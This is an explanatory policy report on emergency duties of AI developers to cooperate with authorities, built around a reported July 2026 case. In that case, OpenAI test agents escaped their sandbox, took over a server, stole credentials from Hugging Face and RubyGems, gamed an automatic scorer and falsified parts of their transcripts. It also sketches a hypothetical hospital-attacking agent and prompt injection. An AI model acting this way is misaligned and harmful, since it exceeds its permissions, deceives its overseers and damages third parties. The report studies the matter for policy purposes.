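# Emergency duties of AI developers to cooperate with public authorities

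## What emergency cooperation duties ask of a company

An emergency cooperation duty legally requires a company to help public authorities during or just after a dangerous incident. Power companies, telephone networks, airlines and nuclear plants have had such duties for decades. Lawmakers are now writing them for AI developers, whose models can carry out long tasks on other people's computers with little supervision.

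Suppose an engineer at an AI company gets an alert at two in the morning. A customer's account is running an agent, a program that uses the company's model to plan and carry out actions on other computers. The agent is moving through a hospital's network and locking patient records. The hospital's staff and the government cyber agency they have called know that something is wrong but not what is causing it. The company can see whose account it is, what the customer typed, what the agent has done since, and which other hospitals it has tried to get into. It can also stop the model from answering.

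A law can require five things of a company. It can make the company tell an authority what it has found (an incident report), answer the authority's questions and hand over records (an information demand), let officials examine its systems, premises or staff directly (an access power), and carry out an instruction such as suspending a model (an emergency order). It can also make the company prepare for an emergency.

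### The five duties

The incident report comes first because officials can do little until they know whom to ask. The company must send it within a set time, without waiting to be asked, and the report can be very short. California's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model, according to the text of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The Future Society, a non-profit that works on emergency planning for AI, warns that "reporting is not response", and a report this short would tell the cyber agency little more than which company to call.

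An information demand legally requires a company to answer an agency's questions. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and into another company's systems, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, listed what officials would want to know: how the company noticed, how long that took, whether similar incidents had happened before, whether any of the harm was continuing, and what would change before the model ran again. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers in addition to reporting rules, because authorities often cannot tell which details they need until something has happened.

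Investigators can find many of the answers in the logs, which record what went into a system, what came out and what it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which records an investigator needs, and its scheme fits the hospital case well. The customer may have told the agent to attack, an innocent customer's agent may have read an email with hostile instructions hidden in it (prompt injection), or the agent may have misunderstood a harmless job, such as tidying up a database. The remedy would be to close the account in the first case, to warn everyone whose agent might read the same email in the second, and to take the model out of service in the third. The customer's prompts, the agent's written reasoning and the record of each tool it used help investigators tell these cases apart. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents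 usually lack such material because companies contribute voluntarily and the records are sensitive.

Written answers will sometimes be insufficient, and officials may want to run the model themselves against a copy of the hospital's network to see whether it attacks again from a different account. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes extensive "black-box" access, which means sending the model inputs and observing its outputs, along with some "white-box" access to its inner workings and the relevant documents and test results. Ortega expects white-box access mainly to speed up the rest, since researchers had no tool that could reliably explain why a model produced a given output.

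To stop the attack itself, officials need an emergency order, a binding instruction to act or to stop acting, which can be limited in scope. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, lists the measures in one bill before Congress: suspending an identified pattern of use, terminating access, stopping inference (the running of a trained model to produce output) and shutting the system down. For the hospital, suspending one account might be enough, and clinics elsewhere could keep using the same model for legitimate work. Some laws in other industries add a step-in power, which lets officials do the work themselves on the company's systems when the company will not or cannot. Perez holds that regulators cannot do this with AI agents, so orders have to go to the companies that control them.

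These duties assume that the company can be reached at any hour, that its logs still exist and that it can shut its model down. A duty of preparation is meant to ensure this by requiring agreed contacts, preserved logs, drills and a shutdown capability, meaning a tested technical ability to slow, suspend or stop a model. Some companies already do part of this. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, the Chinese developer Z.ai reported a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, contact points in government agencies and at least one full live drill in the past year. It also reported testing its ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours, though that could be too slow for an emergency in a hospital. OpenAI reported on-call rotations and a rapid rollback process, which it had used to withdraw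 an update that made one of its models too flattering.

Agreed contacts also guard against fraud. An attacker could pose as an official and order a company to switch off a model that hospitals depend on, so Perez wants every stop command authenticated. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, warns that a six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises an attack planted bit by bit.

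Perez had two language models code about 1,400 entries from a public database of AI incidents and kept 1,213 for analysis. In 632 of these, an off switch was possible but missing. In 506 of those 632 cases, the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to require their use. Among the 35 cases involving agents, however, 30 lacked the technical means. These findings give some support to a duty to build the capability as well as a power to order its use. The support is weak for a case like the hospital, because 23 of those 30 systems were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents.

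### What the developer holds, and what it can stop

These duties fall on developers mainly because they hold the information and the means to respond. Arnold and Llerena describe a major gap between what AI companies and governments know about the technology, which reporting rules are meant to narrow. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue more generally that an intervention works better the more precisely it identifies the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it.

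The new American state laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers usually define these developers by the amount of computing used in training. California sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places heavier obligations on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

An AI developer produces a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Many developers keep the weights to themselves and host the model, so customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model.

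Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and they lose all of those controls over each downloaded copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once, while a developer that has released its weights cannot make anyone install one. Sites that distribute models can take a file down, which deters casual misusers, but a determined one will have kept a copy or will find it elsewhere. Theft of a hosted model's weights creates much the same problem.

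If the hospital's attacker had downloaded the model, the developer would have had no alert, no logs and no way to shut the model off. It could still help a little by explaining how the model behaves, looking for similar abuse on its own hosted models, and perhaps tracing a modified copy by a fingerprint in the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends indirect signals of this kind but concedes that they do not fully make up for what the developer loses. A duty to report or answer questions is therefore still somewhat useful once a model is released, but an order to shut it down is almost useless.

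Even a host has only partial control over an agent, because the agent may run on several companies' machines. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt it.

| Where the halt falls | What it leaves undone | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions already issued may still take effect | The developer |
| The agent's links to tools and services | The agent may retry or find another route | The business deploying the agent |
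| The server running the agent's program | The program can start again elsewhere | That business or its cloud provider |
| The servers running the model | The agent's program keeps running, with commands under way | The developer |
| The processors | Export controls cover who acquires them, not how they run | Chip maker or regulator |
| The electricity supply | Logs may be corrupted, and outside effects remain | Utility or data centre |

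The developer typically controls two of the six points where the agent can be halted. An order addressed only to the developer would stop new instructions from reaching the agent, but commands already sent to the hospital's computers would keep running. Halting the agent at any of these points would not restore a record it had already altered.

### The parts of a duty

Whichever of the five duties a legislature chooses, it has to say whom the duty covers. A threshold based on computing or revenue can leave out a small firm whose model caused the damage, and a law written for developers can miss the cloud provider or the business that deployed the agent. The legislature also has to decide whether the duty covers internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it. Arnold and Llerena expect that the models companies run internally will usually be more capable than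 any on sale, and will sometimes have fewer safeguards.

The trigger, meaning the event or finding that brings the duty into force, is harder to write. It is a "critical safety incident" in California's law and a "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act. Arnold and Llerena object that if a law requires reports only after deaths or enormous losses, officials will learn nothing they would not have heard anyway. A law can instead include near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Under Ortega's approach, the company writes a structured argument before release that its model poses no unacceptable danger to national security, and any later event that weakens a claim in that argument counts as an incident. A company that had claimed its model could not help anyone break into a network would have to report the agent's first success at the hospital, even before any records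 were lost. The drawback is that a company benefits from claiming as little as possible unless someone checks the argument. Perez also finds that AI laws often let the company itself decide whether the trigger has been met.

Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so a company can avoid them by not looking for incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Ortega would allow no more than 24 hours in any case. When the people who must write the report are also handling the incident, a short deadline takes time away from their response. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending only a brief notice at first if a full report would interfere.

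The report also needs to reach an office that can act on it. Perez complains that the California and New York laws do not specify what the receiving office should do with a report or ensure that it has the expertise to intervene. Confidentiality rules then determine how widely the information can be shared. A report on the hospital attack might contain trade secrets, patients' data and enough detail for someone to repeat the attack, yet other hospitals need a warning. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and lets officials share them with other agencies and the federal government.

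Compliance costs money, mostly in staff time and, after a shutdown, in lost sales. A law can make the company bear these costs or compensate it, and the argument for compensation is strongest when the order turns out to have been a mistake. Customers may lose more from a shutdown than the developer does. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

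A company that reports candidly gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. A safe harbour reduces this risk by protecting the company from some penalties or liability when it reports or obeys in good faith. Penalties for refusing also encourage cooperation. In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose AI model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it defies the European Commission's request to restrict or withdraw the model.

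If a court appeal suspends the order, the attack continues, but if the company must obey during the appeal, a mistaken order does damage before a judge reviews it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, the company could seek reconsideration within 48 hours and then go to a federal appeals court, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Perez also proposes that each order state its reasons, expire after a short period unless officials renew it, and set the conditions for switching the system back on.

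### Obligations that resemble emergency duties

AI companies have other dealings with governments that involve the same documents and sometimes the same officials. Routine transparency reports are due on a schedule or when a product launches, whether or not anything has gone wrong. California's law, in the text that AGORA holds, requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers must also send the state a summary, by default every three months, of the risks they have assessed from internal use. These reports may help officials understand a model before an emergency, but no one would have learned about the hospital from them.

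Pre-release testing also gives outsiders access to a model, but to find out what it might do. Curl and Rozenshtein treat the choice between preventing harm and responding to it as basic to the design of any AI rule, and testing is a form of prevention. Companies also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a channel for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

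Criminal investigation is the closest to emergency cooperation, and at the hospital it would probably begin the same night. Detectives want to identify an offender and prove a case, usually with a warrant or subpoena, and may treat the developer simply as a witness, while the cyber agency wants to get the wards working again. These aims can conflict, since shutting down a machine may destroy logs that a prosecutor needs. If no human told the agent to attack, the detectives may find no one to charge, but the hospital would need the developer's help just as badly.

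## The July 2026 OpenAI breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent a weekend breaking into Hugging Face in the first known attack by a large group of AI agents acting without permission. OpenAI's staff connected the intrusion to their agents a week later, after Hugging Face had stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. In the hospital example, by contrast, the developer's engineer gets an alert while the attack is still running.

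OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on these models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on its servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had found one another on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

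The dates below come from OpenAI's report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to the hacking test, and on-call staff let it continue | OpenAI's responders |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal server | OpenAI's responders |
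| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by early that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public and law enforcement |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | OpenAI's responders |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and find the link | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

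### How the companies made the connection

Hugging Face's staff closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without help from OpenAI, because they did not know whose agents they were fighting. They could not tell whether the agents ran on a hosted model, which a company could switch off, or a downloaded one. Their work may not be the only reason the attack ended. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs, including those of every central coordinator they identified, had finished by the morning of 12 July, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

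On 17 July OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged odd account activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, still unaware of any connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

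Reuters gave a different chronology from OpenAI's. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that two people told Reuters OpenAI realised on 16 July that its agent was the source. OpenAI replied that the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. OpenAI's report gives many events to the minute, but logs cannot show when a manager understood what had happened. OpenAI went public about a day after discovery by its own account, and five days after by the Reuters account. Under a law with a 24-hour deadline, that difference could decide whether the company had complied.

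A report before the break-in might have helped more than a faster report after it. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised server offline and preserved its storage, and the next day it told the maker of the server's software about the flaw. OpenAI's leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages to one another. The company now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A duty to report near misses could have produced a notice on 5 July, six days before the break-in. An agency with that notice would have had at least one company to call when Hugging Face's complaint arrived, though it might still have missed the link, as OpenAI's own staff did at first.

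OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to stop the test. It had fully blocked the test by 20 July. Staff reported that all work on the research model's family was shut down by 23 July, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model involved. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had overlooked. These dates suggest that an emergency order to suspend "the model" should cover every version and copy, although they do not show how fast OpenAI could have acted under such an order. Even an order covering every version and copy could be too narrow, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model regained control of the server with keys that earlier agents had left behind.

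### What the authorities learned

Law enforcement learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, which had reported it by 16 July. Reuters identified the agency as the FBI. OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before its own announcement, according to an unnamed source in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reported that a White House official later confirmed that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had received a briefing.

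An OpenAI spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* relays that statement but gives no date and names no agency. OpenAI's account of its initial response lists lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, outside reviewers and affected companies, but no public authority. It is therefore hard to judge whether officials received anything they could use while agents were still active inside OpenAI.

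Legislators had to ask for information. On 31 July, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time. Unlike an information demand, the letter could not compel a response. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later reported that members of Congress had sought key records "to little avail" and that California's attorney general had announced an investigation.

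### The evidence and its limits

OpenAI held most of the evidence and chose who could examine it. It let three outsiders work at its offices for a total of six days: two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work.

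This access improved the explanation of the attack. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) described models seeking the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly sought information about the automatic scorer so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks.

The investigation's terms excluded OpenAI's response, the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they marked. Several of Arnold and Llerena's questions now have fairly detailed answers, but only from OpenAI. An access power would let officials check those answers.

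Officials would also need to verify the logs, because the agents had tampered with some of them. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Hugging Face had its own record of more than 17,000 events in the attack. An investigator could compare such a record with the developer's logs, which is a good reason to require victims to preserve evidence too.

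Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse that record with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users. A duty of preparation could require developers to arrange such access for emergency responders in advance, which would be a small burden.

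### Incidents that surfaced later

The Hugging Face attack came to light within days because the victim noticed it. In September, outside researchers identified another group of agents that had taken over a disused German wiki in May. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. The European Commission told reporters it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it had received it, according to Fortune (2026).

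Some of the same researchers then connected OpenAI to an attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems had suspended new registrations in May while its security team dealt with a flood of malicious packages. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* reported at the time that it was unclear what the attackers were trying to steal. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that there were about 2,000 packages and that the agents had tried to take access keys. OpenAI said the tasks it had given the agents were benign.

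The evidence against OpenAI is circumstantial but fairly strong. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and that the agents fetched files with tricks similar to those the wiki agents used. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that OpenAI was still investigating in mid-September.

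According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison sees two possible explanations: OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, or it knew and kept quiet. A penalty for failing to report would deal with the second problem, but the first calls for a duty to keep and search logs.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*. It disclosed them within days of the announcement. The review suggests that a careful developer can overlook such an event for weeks or months, and that one company's report can lead another to find its own cases. An authority could require every frontier developer to search its logs when one of them reports a new kind of incident.

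### General disclosure rules in the United States

Most of these disclosures were probably voluntary under American law. Congress has not defined an AI incident or decided who should investigate one (Axios, *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026), though members have introduced bills. California's emergency office concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold in the state's AI law, and any duty under EU law may depend on whether the model was on the market. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) surveys the general rules that remain.

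Securities rules require a public company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days if it determines that the incident is material to investors. The company must describe what happened and the likely effect on its finances. A privately held developer has no such duty, and a listed one decides for itself whether an incident is material. OpenAI maintains that the Hugging Face attack did not affect its customers' data or its products. A listed company in that position could plausibly decide it had nothing to disclose, unless lawsuits or lost customers made the damage large enough to matter to shareholders.

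All fifty states require companies to notify people, and sometimes regulators, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. Federal laws add similar duties in fields such as health care and finance. The duty usually falls on the company that was breached. In July that company was Hugging Face, which was still checking whether customers' data had leaked when it publicly disclosed the breach. In the hospital example, the hospital would have to report the exposed records, while the developer that knew the cause would probably not have to notify anyone.

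Consumer protection law lets the Federal Trade Commission act against unfair or deceptive practices. The agency could pursue a developer that concealed known weaknesses or made false claims about its safeguards. The law discourages lying about an incident but sets no deadline for reporting one. Prosecutors could also try to prove that a company recklessly or knowingly let its agents commit a crime. That would be difficult here, since Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

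These laws mostly protect investors, people whose records have leaked and others who have already lost something. The server takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July had no obvious victim of this kind. OpenAI owned the server and had it running again within a day. Merken and Scarcella conclude that, without a data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or an industry-specific trigger, a company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour in testing. OpenAI therefore probably had no clear obligation to disclose the most useful warning before the Hugging Face attack.

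A new reporting duty would need to exclude everyday cheating by models. OpenAI says models commonly find ways to score well without doing the task as intended, and most cases involve looking up an answer on a public website or in a file's history. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced capabilities in high-risk fields or reveal a security failure. These criteria are sensible but leave a company plenty of room to argue that an event doesn't qualify. A narrower test would be whether an agent has gained control of a computer or account that it had no permission to use. This would cover both the 5 July takeover and the Hugging Face attack without requiring a report each time a model looks up an answer.

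## State reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

California already required AI developers to report serious incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws that take effect later. All three laws require developers to notify a state office of certain incidents, but none lets that office order a company to shut down a model. In November 2026, California's governor proposed adding that power.

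### What developers must report in California

SB 53's reporting duty applies to every frontier developer and covers models that a company uses only internally. However, the attorney general can seek a fine for failure to report only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller frontier developers face no fine under the act. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the threshold.

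A developer has to report only critical safety incidents, of which the act lists four kinds. The Institute for Law & AI argues in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* that most of the thresholds are too high and the remaining one is too uncertain. The table compares each kind with the July breach.

| Kind of incident | What makes it reportable | The Hugging Face breach |
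|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No reported theft of OpenAI's weights and no injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No deaths and no known damage on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
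| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls | Behaviour that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

Only the fourth kind gave California much of an argument. The agents had falsified parts of their transcripts and taken over one of OpenAI's servers, and hundreds of them had cooperated in a cyberattack, one of the dangers the act is meant to address. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and that nothing they did made a catastrophe more likely. The act also excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, but that exclusion probably would not have helped OpenAI, because it had designed the test to measure hacking. Even so, California's emergency office concluded that the breach fell below the threshold, and the Institute doubts that any developer could confidently judge an increase in catastrophic risk.

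Another difficulty is that the act covers only incidents involving a model trained above the computing threshold, and the Institute notes that public data do not show whether the research model behind most of the attack exceeded it. A company could therefore lose control of a very capable model and have no duty to report it because the model was trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

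The hospital attack described earlier might not be reportable either, even if a patient died. If a customer had told the agent to attack, the developer would not have lost control of its model in any ordinary sense. Nobody would have stolen the weights, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists further exclusions from catastrophic risk, such as harm done in combination with other software where the model did not materially contribute. Developers are likely to rely on this exclusion often, because agents nearly always work through other software. It would be a weak defence, though, if the agent had found the security hole itself.

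In California, a developer usually has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The 24-hour duty applies only to critical safety incidents, and two of the four kinds do not count until someone has been hurt. It is therefore most likely to apply when one person has already been injured and others are still in danger.

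An ordinary report needs only the four brief entries on the form described earlier. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a developer that learns more "may file an amended report", but it does not have to. Suppose the July breach had qualified. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July, so it could have sent a few sentences on 4 August and reported nothing more. Cal OES might never have heard about the earlier server takeover or the version of the model that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July.

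### What the state can do with a report

Developers and members of the public can file reports through a secure portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Public reports could matter a good deal, because a company like Hugging Face can file one, and in July the victim knew about the attack a week before the developer understood its own part in it.

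Cal OES and the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The Institute points out that the act does not authorise them to share reports with other developers exposed to the same failure, and only arguably allows them to share reports with other states. If an agent exploited a weakness shared by several companies' models, Cal OES could tell the governor but would have no clear authority to warn the other companies.

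From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the public will see only anonymised totals. California had apparently published no count of reports by early December 2026. The first figure may well be very small, but that would be weak evidence that little had gone wrong, since even the Hugging Face breach fell outside the definition of a reportable incident.

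SB 53 does not let Cal OES require a technical investigation or a second report. Large developers' regular summaries of risk from internal use could reveal some of what the incident definition misses, but each company decides which assessments to carry out, so a company that studies its internal models less will have less to report. The attorney general can use general investigative powers, as in the investigation of OpenAI already mentioned, but this is slower and more adversarial than a telephone call would be from an emergency office entitled to an answer.

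How the office sorts its reports will therefore matter more than usual. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It treats the act mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and recommends that the state make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. A researcher studying trends can wait for a complete file, but an emergency officer first needs to know whether the harm is continuing and who else is exposed. California's form includes neither question, though adding both would create almost no extra work for developers.

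Cal OES also needs people who can understand the answers. Michael Chen, a member of the Carnegie writing group, now works there, which suggests that the office is acquiring some expertise. But as Perez complained, the act does not guarantee that the office will have any.

Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to California's or stricter, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state one. This spares companies duplicate paperwork, but the federal rule does not have to require developers to report to California, so Cal OES could lose even the brief notice it gets now unless federal officials agreed to share the reports.

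### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute praised an early version that would have made safety incidents reportable if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". She argued that the theft of model weights should be a huge warning sign before anyone gets hurt. Lawmakers later overhauled the bill and brought it close to California's law. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, describe the remaining differences as minor but meaningful and consider the convergence more important.

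Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, five days before the agents got into Hugging Face. Bill text from the Illinois General Assembly has the same catastrophic threshold as California's law. *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists the same four kinds of incident. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, says the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated.

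| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for large developers' main duties |
| Definition | Four kinds, mostly requiring serious harm | Close to California's | The same four kinds in substance |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Cal OES | A new state oversight office | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
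| Power to order a shutdown | None | None | None |

Large developers in Illinois must report incidents starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) shows that coverage is nearly the same in all three states, although New York exempts universities engaged in academic research. A developer operating in all three will probably plan around the 72-hour deadline and send much the same report everywhere. Illinois requires the same four entries as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so Illinois officials will receive the same information as California officials, only sooner.

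In Illinois, the reporting period starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's starts on the day the developer discovers the incident. Under the Illinois wording, an official would only have to show when OpenAI had the evidence that its agents were responsible, not when a manager there accepted that they were, which OpenAI and Reuters' sources disagree about. The rule is less useful against a developer that never looks at its logs, because it would not learn those facts.

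Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The auditor checks whether a developer substantially complies with the act and examines its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer sends a redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general, and keeps the full report. An audit might reveal before an emergency that a company's alerts go unread, but it would be of little use during one.

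John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument for reporting over fixed technical standards, but a weaker one for the current definitions of what must be reported, since a state that hears only about deaths and billion-dollar losses will learn little about fast-changing models.

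### Changing the definition and adding investigators

The Institute for Law & AI first proposes removing the requirement that harm occur before an event must be reported. Developers would have to report certain events whether or not anyone is hurt: a break-in that reaches unreleased weights, a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself, any "circumvention" by a model of the limits its developer has set, and harm to critical infrastructure. They would also have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which a model materially contributed, either in one of the act's catastrophic-risk categories or through automated AI research. The Hugging Face breach would clearly have to be reported under this proposal.

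The Institute prefers observable events to estimates of risk, which makes its definition much easier to apply. But "circumvention" is very broad and would cover everyday cheating in tests unless legislators limited it to serious cases such as the server takeover.

A wider definition would also need a shorter deadline, which the Institute's list does not include. OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal server. The amended definition would have made this reportable, but the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. A 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report by 8 July, three days before the break-in began.

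The Institute would require companies to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, to stop them from avoiding reports by not looking. This is sensible, though people could dispute what counts as "reasonable". OpenAI had monitoring tools and staff on call, but the staff still missed the significance of what they saw.

The Institute would have developers report near misses and anything else they consider important for national security or for public health or safety. It argues that a duty this broad creates little legal uncertainty because it depends on what the developer believes. That also makes the duty hard to enforce, because a prosecutor would have to show what the company thought, and its lawyers might well advise staff not to write such thoughts down. The clause would mostly help companies that already want to report and need a confidential place to do so.

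Two of the amendments are meant to keep the law current. One would let Cal OES add categories of incident by regulation. An agency could then keep enlarging a duty backed by fines without a vote in the legislature, though public consultation and a right to challenge new categories in court would partly address this concern. The other would make frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, of any size, because the Institute expects smaller models to outperform today's frontier models soon. If that is right, the amendment does not go far enough, because a company that had trained only efficient models below the threshold would still not count as a frontier developer.

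The Institute would also let Cal OES compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, examine its systems with the help of outside experts, and publish findings. These powers would fill the largest gap in SB 53. With them, officials could have asked OpenAI for records of its dealings with law enforcement and of the shutdown, neither of which the outside investigators were free to examine. Opponents could fairly object that the state already has general investigative powers, which the Institute concedes, and that an emergency office is an odd choice to take testimony. The office would also hold sensitive data about customers and security flaws that thieves would want.

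Compelled testimony can also make a company less candid. An engineer who knows that a frank first report may lead to questioning under oath has a reason to write a vague one. In a separate article on EU law, the Institute suggests giving those who report protection from sanctions, as aviation regulators do, but its California amendments include no safe harbour. They should include a limited one, which could prevent a fine based solely on a prompt and honest report while leaving the company liable for the damage itself.

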